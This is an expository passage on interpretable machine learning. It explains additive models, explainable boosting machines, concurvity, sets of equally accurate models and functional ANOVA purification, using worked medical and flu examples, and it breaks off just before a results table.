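A linear model has one weight for each input. The weight of 0.05 on age in the hospital formula applies to every patient, so a reader doesn't have to follow a path of conditions to interpret it, as they would in a tree. But a weight also depends on the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can change sign depending on which other inputs are included.

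Invented figures for a town with 1,000 old and 1,000 young residents show how this happens.

| Residents | Number vaccinated | Flu risk without vaccination | Flu risk with vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 of 1,000 | 20% | 12% |
| Young | 200 of 1,000 | 4% | 2.4% |
| All | 1,000 of 2,000 | 7.2% | 10.1% |

Vaccination cuts the risk by two fifths in both groups. However, most of the vaccinated residents are old, and the old catch flu much more often. The town can expect about 101 cases among its 1,000 vaccinated residents (96 old and 5 young) and only 72 among the unvaccinated (40 old and 32 young). If vaccination is the only input, a linear model therefore gives it a weight of +2.9 percentage points. If the model also has an input for age group, the best-fitting formula is

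risk in % = 4.64 + 12.8 × old − 4.8 × vaccinated,

where "old" and "vaccinated" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weight of −4.8 is the average of the 8-point fall among the old and the 1.6-point fall among the young.

A clinic that knows only who is vaccinated can still use the positive weight to predict who will catch flu. The weight is misleading if someone reads it as the effect of the vaccine, and they can't tell from the one-input model that age is missing.

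### From weights to curves

The two-input formula predicts a risk of 4.64 − 4.8 = −0.16% for vaccinated young people, which is impossible. A straight line also can't describe how risk depends on an input such as body temperature, where both low and high values are dangerous.

Generalized additive models, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, deal with both problems. Their general form is

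g(E[y]) = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fp(xp).

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the average length of stay or the probability of flu, and β0 is a constant. Each f is a shape function, a curve that turns the value of one input into its contribution to the prediction. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Many additive models also include a few terms for pairs of inputs.

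The link function g sets the scale on which the contributions add up. For hospital stays, g can leave the outcome unchanged. In the flu town, g can be a logarithm, so that adding contributions multiplies the risk. The model starts from 4%, multiplies by 5 for old people and by 0.6 for vaccinated people, and matches all four risks in the table exactly. For outcomes that either happen or don't, the usual choice is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability. A log-odds score of 0 means a probability of 50%. On this scale, the probability stays between 0 and 1 whatever the contributions add up to.

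A person reads the model by plotting each curve. To follow one prediction, they look up each curve's height at the patient's value, add the heights and convert the sum into a prediction. This is easy even for a large model, although *Additive Models Explained* (2025) questions whether other kinds of explanation can always be computed efficiently for additive models.

### How a program fits the curves

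Backfitting, the original method, estimates one curve at a time. It starts with every curve flat at zero. For each input in turn, it subtracts the current contributions of all the other curves from the outcomes and fits a new smooth curve to what remains. It cycles through the inputs until the curves stop changing.

In the flu town, the program first gives vaccination a weight of +2.9 percentage points because it has not fitted age yet. After fitting age, it refits vaccination and gets −2.0. The next two rounds give −3.8 and −4.4, and the weight gradually approaches −4.8. If the program stopped after its first step, the weight would have the wrong sign even though the data included age.

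The explainable boosting machine is a newer kind of additive model that builds each curve from small decision trees. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first implementation, as part of a free software package. The program takes the inputs in turn. For each one, it trains a tree on the model's current errors, using only that input, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the input's curve. Because each step changes a curve only slightly, instead of redrawing it completely as backfitting does, the order of the inputs hardly matters.

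For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds. The program also repeats the training on different samples of the data and averages the resulting curves (*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, 2025). The finished model can come from a very large number of trees, but all the trees for one input add up to a single step-shaped curve, so the reader needs to see only that curve. The program stores it as a lookup table.

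These models can be about as accurate as much less readable ones. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random person with the outcome higher than a random person without it. For predicting high incomes from census data, Nori and colleagues report an AUC of 0.928 for the explainable boosting machine, equal to the best of the large tree ensembles they tried, and 0.907 for logistic regression, a linear model of the log-odds. But on credit-card fraud, logistic regression did slightly better than the boosting machine (0.979 against 0.975), so curves are not always worth the extra complexity.

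### The asthma curve

The best-known success of reading one curve on its own concerns pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

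The researchers also tried a method that learns readable rules. One rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have turned away people who are at high risk without that treatment.

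The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks for the clinical trial because they could not tell what else might need correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have noticed. The project used logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the researchers only had to change one weight to fix this.

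Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model had a curve for each of 46 inputs, and the final version added terms for ten pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.854 for the single-input curves alone and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the additive model achieved most of that gain.

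The model's asthma graph shows that asthma lowers the predicted risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also slope downwards, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients may get care earlier. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about this work, adds that the old networks had probably learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. This supports the decision to reject the networks, which probably had more problems than the one already found.

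A doctor can repair the model by flattening the asthma graph, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other curves. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that whether the graph needs repair depends on how the model is used. The original model is right for an insurer forecasting deaths under the usual care, but wrong for deciding who gets that care. People could find the pattern by reading the curve, but they needed medical knowledge to see that it was dangerous.

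Other curves revealed oddities in how hospitals had recorded the data. For instance, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0 in the table, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The table had no rates between 40 and 120, so the curve's shape across that range isn't based on any patients.

### Adding scores is not adding probabilities

The heights of the pneumonia curves are log-odds scores. The death rate is near 10%, which corresponds to a baseline score of about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, being under 50 subtracts 0.27, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. The table shows the results for two patients whose other contributions are zero.

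| Age | Score without fever | Risk of death | Score with fever | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | −1.85 | 13.6% | −0.85 | 29.9% |
| 40 | −2.47 | 7.8% | −1.47 | 18.7% |

The fever adds the same score to both patients, but it raises the older patient's risk by 16 percentage points and the younger one's by 11. A reader can understand the fever curve on its own in log-odds, but to work out how many percentage points a fever adds, they also need to know all the patient's other contributions.

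### A free constant between curves

The data only show whether the sum of the contributions is right, so they leave open how the model divides that sum among its curves. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, start with the simplest case. For any number Δ,

f1(x1) + f2(x2) = [f1(x1) + Δ] + [f2(x2) − Δ].

For a 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 150, the hospital formula adds 3 days for age and 3 for blood pressure. With Δ = 100, it would add 103 days for age and subtract 97 for blood pressure. The prediction would still be 7 days, but the contributions would make no sense.

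The cure is to centre the curves. The program shifts each curve up or down until its average over the training data is zero, and puts the difference into the constant β0. Adding any Δ other than zero would now spoil the average, so each curve has only one possible height. If the hospital's patients have an average age of 50 and an average blood pressure of 130, the centred formula is

days = 6.1 + 0.05 × (age − 50) + 0.02 × (blood pressure − 130).

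The patient now gets 6.1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 7 days. Centring also gives each contribution a clear meaning, since a positive one raises the prediction compared with the average patient. Caruana and colleagues note that a person can delete a centred curve without biasing the predictions overall.

The meaning of a contribution depends on who is in the data. At a hospital where the average age is 70, the same formula would give this 60-year-old a contribution of −0.5 days for age. Comparing contributions between two hospitals therefore requires both averages, even if the curves have the same shape.

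### Concurvity

If the inputs are independent of one another, the free constant is the only ambiguity, as *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) notes. Real inputs are rarely independent. Concurvity is a dependence between inputs that lets a sum of other shape functions approximate one shape function. With two inputs, this means that there are curves h1 and h2 for which h1(x1) ≈ h2(x2) in every case. For any number Δ, it follows that

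f1(x1) + f2(x2) ≈ [f1(x1) + Δ × h1(x1)] + [f2(x2) − Δ × h2(x2)].

Changing Δ now changes the shapes of the curves as well as their heights. Centring doesn't prevent this, because h1 and h2 can also average to zero.

Blood pressure recorded in two units is the simplest example, with straight lines for h1 and h2. Curves for different inputs can also be interchangeable when the inputs have no correlation. Suppose one column records how far a patient's temperature is above or below normal, and another records only the size of the difference. If deviations in both directions are equally common, the correlation between the columns is zero. But a V-shaped curve for the first column has exactly the same effect as a straight line for the second. The model can use either, split the effect between them, or combine a steep line with an upside-down V that cancels most of it.

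*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) tested a pair of inputs like this on a neural additive model, in which a separate small neural network draws each curve. The outcome depended directly on only one of the two inputs, yet the model used both, and their contributions had a correlation of 0.92. More flexible curves make the problem worse because they can match each other in more ways. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the part of a curve that comes from concurvity has no causal meaning and does not even describe an association.

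Caruana and colleagues' second case study probably contains an example. Their model for predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days has 3,956 inputs. It gave one patient a 93% probability of returning. The four largest contributions came from the patient's number of hospital stays ever (0.31), in the last 12 months (0.30), in the last 6 months (0.28) and in the last 3 months (0.21). These inputs overlap heavily, since a stay last week counts in all four. Their total contribution of 1.1 is informative, but the training method may have had a lot of freedom in how to divide it among them.

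### Different inputs, almost the same error

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew the true formula. They generated seven inputs, X1 to X7, several of which they calculated from the others with a little random noise. The outcome was

Y = 2 × X1² + X5³ + 2 × sin(X6) + noise.

Only X1, X5 and X6 affect Y directly. But X5 is X3² plus slight noise, so X3⁶ closely approximates X5³. The researchers trained neural additive models five times on each of three sets of inputs and measured their typical error on new data.

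| Inputs | Error (average of five runs) | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 | 0.010 |
| X1, X5, X6 | 0.528 | 0.012 |
| X1, X3, X6 | 0.539 | 0.009 |

The noise in Y alone causes an error of about 0.5, so all three sets predict nearly as well as any model could. The difference between 0.528 and 0.539 is about as large as the spread between repeated runs. Someone who reads the third model's curves will conclude that X3 influences the outcome and will learn nothing about X5. With enough data, X5 should predict Y slightly better than X3, because X3 doesn't contain the noise in X5, but with a real dataset nobody would have the true formula to check against.

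Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found similar differences between models in real data. They trained additive models with several methods on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would offend again. Three models had similar accuracy, but race had no effect on the predicted risk in one of them and a strong effect in another. The models also differed in whether the length of a defendant's stay mattered.

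The training method explains part of the difference. The standard explainable boosting machine is trained on each input in turn. The version whose race curve was flat was trained at each step on the input that reduced the error most, so it relied on a few strong inputs and rarely used race. If those inputs are correlated with race, they can absorb its effect, and a reader who checks only the race curve will miss it. The two versions differed by only 0.5% in overall loss (the measure of error that training minimises), but the loss for Asian defendants was 6% higher with the version that used fewer inputs. There were only 31 Asian defendants, and for the 11 Native American defendants the loss was lower with that version, so these group figures are weak evidence, but the conflict between the curves doesn't depend on them.

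Concurvity also limits what a doctor can achieve by editing one curve. If asthma and chronic lung disease often occur together, the lung-disease curve may include some of asthma's misleading benefit, which flattening the asthma curve will not remove. Deleting the asthma column and retraining could move even more of that benefit into the lung-disease curve. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing inputs and retraining would change some of the remaining curves.

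### Penalties for overlapping curves

Siems and colleagues proposed making the program avoid concurvity during training. Their method minimises

prediction error + λ × average |correlation between fi(xi) and fj(xj)|,

where the average covers all pairs of inputs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When two curves cancel each other or do the same work, their contributions are strongly correlated, so the model has to pay for the overlap.

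Siems and colleagues tested the penalty on California house prices, with 60 training runs using it and 60 without. Without the penalty, the contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled out, so each curve looked important even though their combined effect was small. With it, both curves became small, and the importance of each input varied less between runs. Income had little correlation with the other inputs, and its curve hardly changed. The typical error on new data rose from 0.58 to 0.64, or about 10%. The researchers consider the overall loss of accuracy acceptable, but a bank or a hospital might not.

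Zhang and colleagues object that the resulting model can still be arbitrary. When two inputs are identical, the penalty pushes the model to use only one of them, and chance determines which. The curves then look clean but don't show that the other input would have worked equally well. The experiments of Siems and colleagues confirm this for identical inputs, but when the correlation was 0.9, the model was more likely to pick the input that determined the outcome.

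Another objection is that two contributions can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues showed this with two strongly correlated inputs. As they increased the penalty, the correlation between the curves' contributions fell, but a nonlinear dependence remained, and it was still hard to tell what each input contributed. The same seems to have happened in the experiment with the V-shaped curve, where the penalty reduced the correlation from 0.92 to −0.03, but one contribution was then roughly the absolute value of the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising a measure that also detects nonlinear dependence.

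A reader can also interpret such inputs as a group. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models* (2025) proposes measuring the importance of whole groups of inputs. In one of its experiments, an input and a slightly noisy copy of it received nearly opposite curves and equal importance scores, from which a reader learns little about either input. For the patient with many hospital stays, the sensible reading would be that recent and earlier stays together add 1.1 to the score. This is more reliable than four separate readings, but a person can no longer interpret each input in the group separately.

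### Sets of equally good models

Researchers can show people all the models that are almost as accurate as the best one, instead of having the program select a single model. This group is called the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes such sets to noise in the world and argues that a large set is likely to include simple models.

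*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to describe this set for additive models with step-shaped curves. Once the positions of the steps are fixed, a model is a list of step heights, which is a point in a space with one dimension per step. The models whose loss is within, for example, 1% of the lowest loss occupy a region of that space. The method fits the largest ellipsoid it can inside that region. It can then draw thousands of good models from the ellipsoid, or search it for a model with a particular property.

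In a diabetes dataset, blood glucose was the most important input across the whole set of models, which is a much stronger finding than a high score in one model. In the same data, the blood-pressure curve had a jump at about 60. A user who expected the curve to fall steadily could get a good model with that shape in 0.04 seconds. When Zhong and colleagues instead asked for a curve with the jump levelled out, no model in the set matched exactly, and the closest one kept a small step.

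They also examined a model of deaths in intensive care whose curve for the PF ratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood, dipped suddenly at about 330. Of 10,000 good models, 7,012 had a downward jump there, but some of the others had an upward one. Only about 0.01% of the data fell in that range, so the height of the curve there hardly affected the loss.

Chang and colleagues had found a sharp drop in risk at 332 in the same dataset. They explained that doctors often don't measure the ratio in healthier patients, and that someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The drop would then reflect a real group of low-risk patients. The two findings seem compatible only if Zhong and colleagues examined a narrow range next to the filled-in value. A person who saw only one model's curve could not have told whether the pattern in this part of it was solid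 or an accident of fitting.

Zhang and colleagues think showing experts several models is the best compromise for now, at least when the goal is to learn about the data. If an organisation only wants to automate a decision, they think a single model with predictable behaviour may be enough.

A set of models is much harder to understand than a single model. Zhong and colleagues ask how a person could comprehend so many possibilities, and suggest an interactive display. A chart with a range for each curve would help, but the ranges are not independent. If a model includes blood pressure in two units, either weight can be large or small, but choosing one fixes the other. Zhong and colleagues saw this dependence in the diabetes data, where an input's maximum importance was lower if all the other curves had to stay the same.

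The choice between good models can also affect people directly. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) emphasises that two models with the same overall accuracy may make different predictions for the same person. It cites earlier work in which these disagreements were greatest for borderline cases and disproportionately affected minorities. A developer could also search the good models for one whose curve for race is flat and present it as unbiased, even though correlated inputs carried the same effect.

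### How hard a curve is to read

If many models are equally accurate, a developer could choose the one whose curves are easiest to read. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) raises the question of which model would suit a particular user. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, looked for a property of curves that predicts how much effort they take to read.

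They generated 1,120 curves by training three kinds of additive model on 20 real datasets, and selected 144 that varied widely in appearance. They removed all labels and context from the plots. Of the 83 people they recruited, 57 passed a test of reading line graphs and took part. The participants practised reading values from curves, then rated how much mental effort the plots took, from 1 (very, very low) to 9 (very, very high). At least 12 people rated each plot.

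The best predictor was the number of kinks, which the study defines as local peaks and troughs. The raw count explained 73.2% of the variance in the average ratings, and its logarithm explained 86.4%. The formula is

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks).

It predicts an effort of 3.9 for a curve with 4 kinks, 4.4 for one with 6 and 7.1 for one with 50. The first few kinks raise the predicted effort most. Going from one kink to two adds 0.56 points, while going from eleven to twelve adds 0.11.

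The kink count was not much better than some alternatives. It explained 86.4%, while the logarithm of the number of stretches between changes of trend explained 85.7%. When people had to say which of two curves took more effort, the formula based on kinks agreed with them 75.4% of the time, and one based on the length of the line agreed 78.3% of the time. The 86.4% is for averages over at least a dozen people, so it doesn't show how well kinks predict one person's experience.

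The ratings measure how hard the curves felt, not whether people understood them. Kruschel and colleagues mention a preliminary analysis in which more people made mistakes on the curves that the formula scored as harder. But participants judged isolated curves without knowing what they represented, whereas a doctor using the pneumonia model has to combine dozens of curves and relate them to medicine.

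A developer who minimises kinks may also remove real patterns. Chang and colleagues fitted one model to the intensive-care data using splines, which produce smooth curves. Its curve for the PF ratio could not drop sharply at 332, so it bent across the range from 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk for patients in that range.

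## Interactions between inputs in additive models

An additive model with one curve per input cannot represent an effect that depends on two inputs together. For example, demand for hire bikes depends on the hour, but people ride at different times on workdays and weekends, so no single curve for the hour is right for both. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) trained several models to predict hourly demand from 13 inputs. An additive model without interactions left 17.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.6% for a neural network. An additive model that also had terms for small groups of inputs left 6.2%.

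Whether two inputs interact depends on the scale on which the model adds contributions. In the flu town, vaccination lowers the risk by 8 percentage points for old people and by 1.6 for young people, so age and vaccination interact on the risk scale. They don't interact on a logarithmic scale, because vaccination multiplies the risk by 0.6 in both groups. A claim that two inputs interact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the link function.

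### Effects of every order

Functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance") splits any function with a finite variance into a constant, a main effect for each input, a term for each pair of inputs, a term for each group of three, and so on:

f(x) = f0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj) + … + f12…d(x1, …, xd).

The constant f0 is the average prediction. If the inputs are independent, the other terms are also easy to calculate. The main effect of x1 is the average prediction for cases with a given value of x1, minus the constant. The term for x1 and x2 is the average prediction for cases with given values of both, minus the constant and the two main effects. Each higher term is likewise what remains after subtracting the terms for all smaller groups of the same inputs. In one formula, the term for a group S is

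fS = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × E[f | xT],

where the sum runs over all groups T within S, including S itself and the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in S.

Suppose a hospital moves patients to intensive care if they have both a fever (x1 = 1) and low oxygen (x2 = 1). The function "x1 and x2" is 1 for these patients and 0 for everyone else. Suppose also that half of the patients have each symptom, and that the symptoms are independent. A quarter of patients then have both, so the constant is 1/4. Half of the patients with a fever also have low oxygen, so the function averages 1/2 for them, and the main effect of a fever is 1/2 − 1/4 = +1/4. For patients without a fever, the function averages 0 and the main effect is −1/4. The main effects of oxygen are the same.

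| x1 | x2 | Constant | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 1 |

The two main effects and the interaction always equal either 1/4 or −1/4, so each has a variance of 1/16. With independent inputs, these variances add up to the variance of the function, 3/16. The interaction therefore accounts for a third of the variance, and a model that adds up a separate curve for each input can explain at most two thirds.

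### The same rule in another hospital

These numbers depend on the patients as well as the rule. If nine out of ten patients in a ward have each symptom, the same rule splits into quite different parts.

| | Each symptom in 50% of patients | Each symptom in 90% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Main effect of a symptom that is present | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Main effect of a symptom that is absent | −0.25 | −0.81 |
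| Interaction if both are present | +0.25 | +0.01 |
| Interaction if only one is present | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Interaction if neither is present | +0.25 | +0.81 |
| Share of the variance in the interaction | 33% | 5% |

If each symptom occurs in a share p of patients, the interaction accounts for (1 − p)/(1 + p) of the variance, or 82% when p is 10%. Someone comparing the three hospitals could easily conclude that fever and oxygen work together in one and almost separately in another, although all three apply the same rule to every patient.

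### Why most models stop at pairs

A model with 30 inputs can have 30 main effects, 435 two-way interactions, 4,060 three-way interactions and 27,405 four-way interactions. Counting interactions of every size, it can have more than a billion terms.

Each term also gets larger as it includes more inputs. If a program divides every input into ten bands, a pair of inputs has 100 combinations of bands, a group of three has 1,000 and a group of four has 10,000. The 14,199 patients in the pneumonia data would average 142 per combination for a pair, 14 for a group of three and 1.4 for a group of four. Few datasets are large enough to estimate many terms with four inputs.

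The other reason to stop at pairs is that they are easy to plot. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) argued that an additive model stays intelligible with some pairwise terms, because each can be drawn as a heat map, with one input on each axis and colour showing the contribution. A term for three inputs needs a separate heat map for each band of the third input, and a term for four needs a hundred heat maps if each input has ten bands.

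Explainable boosting machines can contain terms with three or more inputs, according to InterpretML's *EBM Internals*. However, the software leaves three-input terms out of its graphs of the whole model, as a warning in InterpretML's worked example *Custom Interactions* shows. It can still list their exact contributions to a single prediction.

*LIT-LVM* (Nemati, Huang and Xu, 2025) describes pairs as the usual "sweet spot" between flexibility and interpretability. Even pairs make a model harder to read, though. *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) points out that a person who wants to understand one input may have to analyse several interactions that involve it. In a model with 30 inputs and all 435 pairs, each input appears in 29 heat maps as well as its own curve. Developers therefore keep only some of the pairs. The explainable boosting machine in CRAN's *Package {ebm}*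 keeps 0.9 pairs per input by default. For 30 inputs this makes 27 pairs, so an average input appears in about two of them.

### How a program chooses the pairs

The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues has terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 inputs. Fitting a full term for every pair to find the best ones would take too long on large datasets, so Lou and colleagues developed a quick test called FAST.

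The program first fits all the main effects and calculates the remaining errors. For each pair of inputs, it then cuts each input's range once, which sorts the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average error in each quadrant. It tries every position of the two cuts and records the lowest squared error. The pairs with the lowest squared errors rank highest.

In the intensive-care example with evenly split symptoms, the main effects leave an error of +1/4 for patients with both symptoms or neither, and −1/4 for patients with only one. The four quadrants match these errors exactly, so FAST would rank the pair highly.

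The test is fast because the program keeps running totals for both inputs, so it doesn't have to go back to the data for each new position of the cuts. It looks up the total for one quadrant and finds the other three by subtraction. Lou and colleagues designed the test for datasets with up to thousands of inputs. Millions of inputs would form trillions of pairs, too many even for this test.

A single cut per input can miss more complicated patterns. If the errors alternate like the squares of a four-by-four chessboard, the best pair of cuts captures only a ninth of their variance, even though the two inputs completely determine the errors. In Lou and colleagues' experiments, FAST still ranked pairs close to the true order, so such patterns may be rare or weak in practice.

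Correlated inputs can produce false pairs, which appear to interact but don't. For example, if smoking makes chronic illnesses more serious and older patients have more of these illnesses, smoking and age may look like an interacting pair. The program may then select them before it finds the true pair, smoking and illness. Lou and colleagues expected the false pair to lose importance once the true one is in the model, if the program refits everything after each addition. Such refitting takes too long on large datasets, so their faster version relaxes this requirement.

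Other methods narrow the search with a heredity rule. Nemati and colleagues explain that, under strong heredity, a pair can enter the model only if both of its inputs already have main effects. Weak heredity requires only one of the inputs to have a main effect. These rules save a lot of computation, but they exclude inputs that matter only in combination.

Nemati and colleagues instead assume that the pairs' weights follow a simple pattern. Their method gives each input a short list of numbers and pulls each pair's weight towards a value calculated from its two inputs' lists. With 30 inputs and two numbers for each, 60 numbers roughly describe all 435 pairs. The weights can still differ from the pattern if the data support it. The method predicted better than several alternatives, particularly when there were many pairs and few cases.

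### Purification

A model trained with pairwise terms may not have the terms that functional ANOVA would give, because a pair's heat map can also represent any effect of either input alone. Training can therefore put part of a main effect into the pair without changing any prediction. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with four models that look contradictory but compute the same function. The table shows three ways of writing "x1 and x2".

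| Constant | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 1 if both are 1, otherwise 0 |
| 0 | x1 | x2 | −1 if at least one is 1, otherwise 0 |
| 1/4 | ±1/4 | ±1/4 | +1/4 if they are equal, −1/4 if they differ |

In the first row, neither symptom has any effect on its own. In the second, each has a large effect on its own, and the interaction looks like a penalty for having any symptoms. People reading the two models would draw contradictory conclusions.

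Even the direction of a main effect can depend on how the function is written. *SCAN* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example x1 + x2 + x1x2, which also equals −x1 + x2 + x1(x2 + 2). The main effect of x1 rises in the first form and falls in the second. In a third form, (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) − 1, neither input has a main effect.

Centring removes the free constant between two curves, but it is not enough for pairs. If x1 and x2 are independent and both average zero, each term in x2 + x1(x2 + 1) also averages zero, yet the pair term still includes the whole main effect of x1. Functional ANOVA requires the pair term to average zero over x2 for every value of x1, and over x1 for every value of x2. The term x1(x2 + 1) fails this condition because at x1 = 1 its average over x2 is 1.

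Lengerich and colleagues call a model "purified" when all its terms meet this condition. An effect then belongs to a pair only if main effects can't account for it. Their program purifies a finished model by moving averages out of its tables. For "x1 and x2" with evenly split symptoms, it works as follows:

1. The pair starts as a table with the row (0, 0) for patients without a fever and the row (0, 1) for patients with one. The row averages are 0 and 1/2.
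2. The program moves these averages into the main effect of fever. The second row becomes (−1/2, +1/2).
3. The column for normal oxygen now contains 0 and −1/2, and the column for low oxygen contains 0 and +1/2. The program moves their averages, −1/4 and +1/4, into the main effect of oxygen.
4. The table now contains +1/4 where the symptoms agree and −1/4 where they differ. The main effect of fever is 0 or 1/2, so the program moves its average of 1/4 into the constant.

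In a model with larger groups, the program starts with the largest groups and works down, from groups of three to pairs, then to main effects and the constant. If the inputs are independent, one pass through the rows and columns of a table is enough. Otherwise, correcting the columns disturbs the rows, and the program has to repeat both steps. Lengerich and colleagues proved that the amount left to move shrinks at least as fast as if it halved with each repetition.

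Purification also shows that "and" and "or" contain the same kind of interaction, a version of "exactly one of the two". The purified form of "x1 or x2" has a constant of 3/4, the same main effects as "x1 and x2", and an interaction of the same size with the opposite sign.

### What correlated inputs change

Suppose half of the patients still have each symptom, but the symptoms now usually occur together. 40% of patients have both, 40% have neither and 10% have each symptom alone. The purified form of the intensive-care rule then has a constant of 0.4 and main effects of ±0.25. The interaction is +0.1 for patients with both symptoms or neither, and −0.4 for patients with only one.

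The variances of these terms no longer add up to the total. Each main effect accounts for 26% of the variance and the interaction for 17%. The remaining 31% comes from the two main effects rising and falling together, and there is no natural way to divide it between fever and oxygen.

The purified form is still unique, but only if every combination of values can occur. If every patient had both symptoms or neither, the data could not separate the two main effects. This is an extreme case of concurvity, which purification cannot fix. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a unique and stable answer for continuous inputs by assuming that no region of possible values is too sparsely populated. Many real tables break this assumption because some combinations, such as a ten-year-old with a university degree, do not occur.

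The program also has to estimate how common each combination is. Lengerich and colleagues considered treating all combinations as equally common, using the counts in the training data, and smoothing those counts. The choice doesn't affect the predictions, but it can change the size of every effect a person reads.

Researchers also define interactions between correlated inputs in different ways. Enouen and Liu apply the averaging formula for independent inputs to correlated ones. For example, suppose the function is x1 + x2, and both inputs follow a bell curve with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. For a given x1, the average of x2 is half of x1, so the main effects become 1.5x1 and 1.5x2. Together, these main effects include the shared information twice, and a pair term of −0.5(x1 + x2) corrects for this. Enouen and Liu call such a term a redundant interaction, as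 opposed to a synergistic one, in which the inputs provide more information together than separately. In the purified form, x1 + x2 has no interaction.

Altitude and soil type both predict which tree species grows in a place, but they are partly redundant, because some soils occur only at high altitudes. In one dataset, a model with main effects alone identified the species in 72.4% of cases, a neural network in 80.4%, and an additive model with low-order interactions in 82.2%. Separate curves can represent a sum like x1 + x2 however strongly the inputs are correlated, so redundancy alone can't explain the 9.8-point gain from adding interactions to the main effects. There is probably some synergy between the inputs too.

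### Parity

The parity function is 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. A staircase light with a switch at each end works this way, since flipping either switch always changes the light. If each switch is up half of the time, independently of the other, the light is on half of the time. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't change that fraction, so both main effects are zero. The interaction is +1/2 when the switches differ and −1/2 when they agree.

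With 30 such inputs, knowing 29 of them doesn't help predict whether the output is 0 or 1. Every term with 1 to 29 inputs is therefore zero, which leaves only the constant 1/2 and the term for all 30 inputs. That term equals the original function minus 1/2, so functional ANOVA doesn't split the function into simpler parts, even though the rule is easy to state and anyone can apply it by counting.

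The methods for choosing pairs cannot find parity either. With three inputs, every pair has an average error of zero in all four quadrants, so FAST detects only chance patterns in the sample. A heredity rule excludes even the interaction in the staircase light, because neither switch has a main effect.

The main effects are zero only because the switches are independent and equally likely to be up or down. If they are independent but each is up 90% of the time, the main effects account for 78% of the variance. Raising one switch then usually turns the light off, because the other is usually up.

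People who want one number per input often use Shapley values, which explain a single prediction by dividing each interaction equally among its inputs. For the staircase light, a raised switch gets −1/4 if the other switch is up and +1/4 if it is down. The reader can learn nothing about the switch from this number without also knowing the position of the other one. Enouen and Liu proved that Shapley values are enough to answer every question about a function only if it has no interactions, as they define them. As a practical check, they suggest training an additive model without interactions on the same data. If it is as accurate as the complicated model, the Shapley values are generally trustworthy.

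### What stopping at pairs costs

Real data rarely resemble parity. Xiong and colleagues compared three groups of models on six datasets: additive models with main effects only, additive models that also include pairwise interactions, and models with no limit on interactions. The table gives the best result in each group, excluding their own new model. Lower is better for the first two datasets, and higher is better for the other four, which use AUC.

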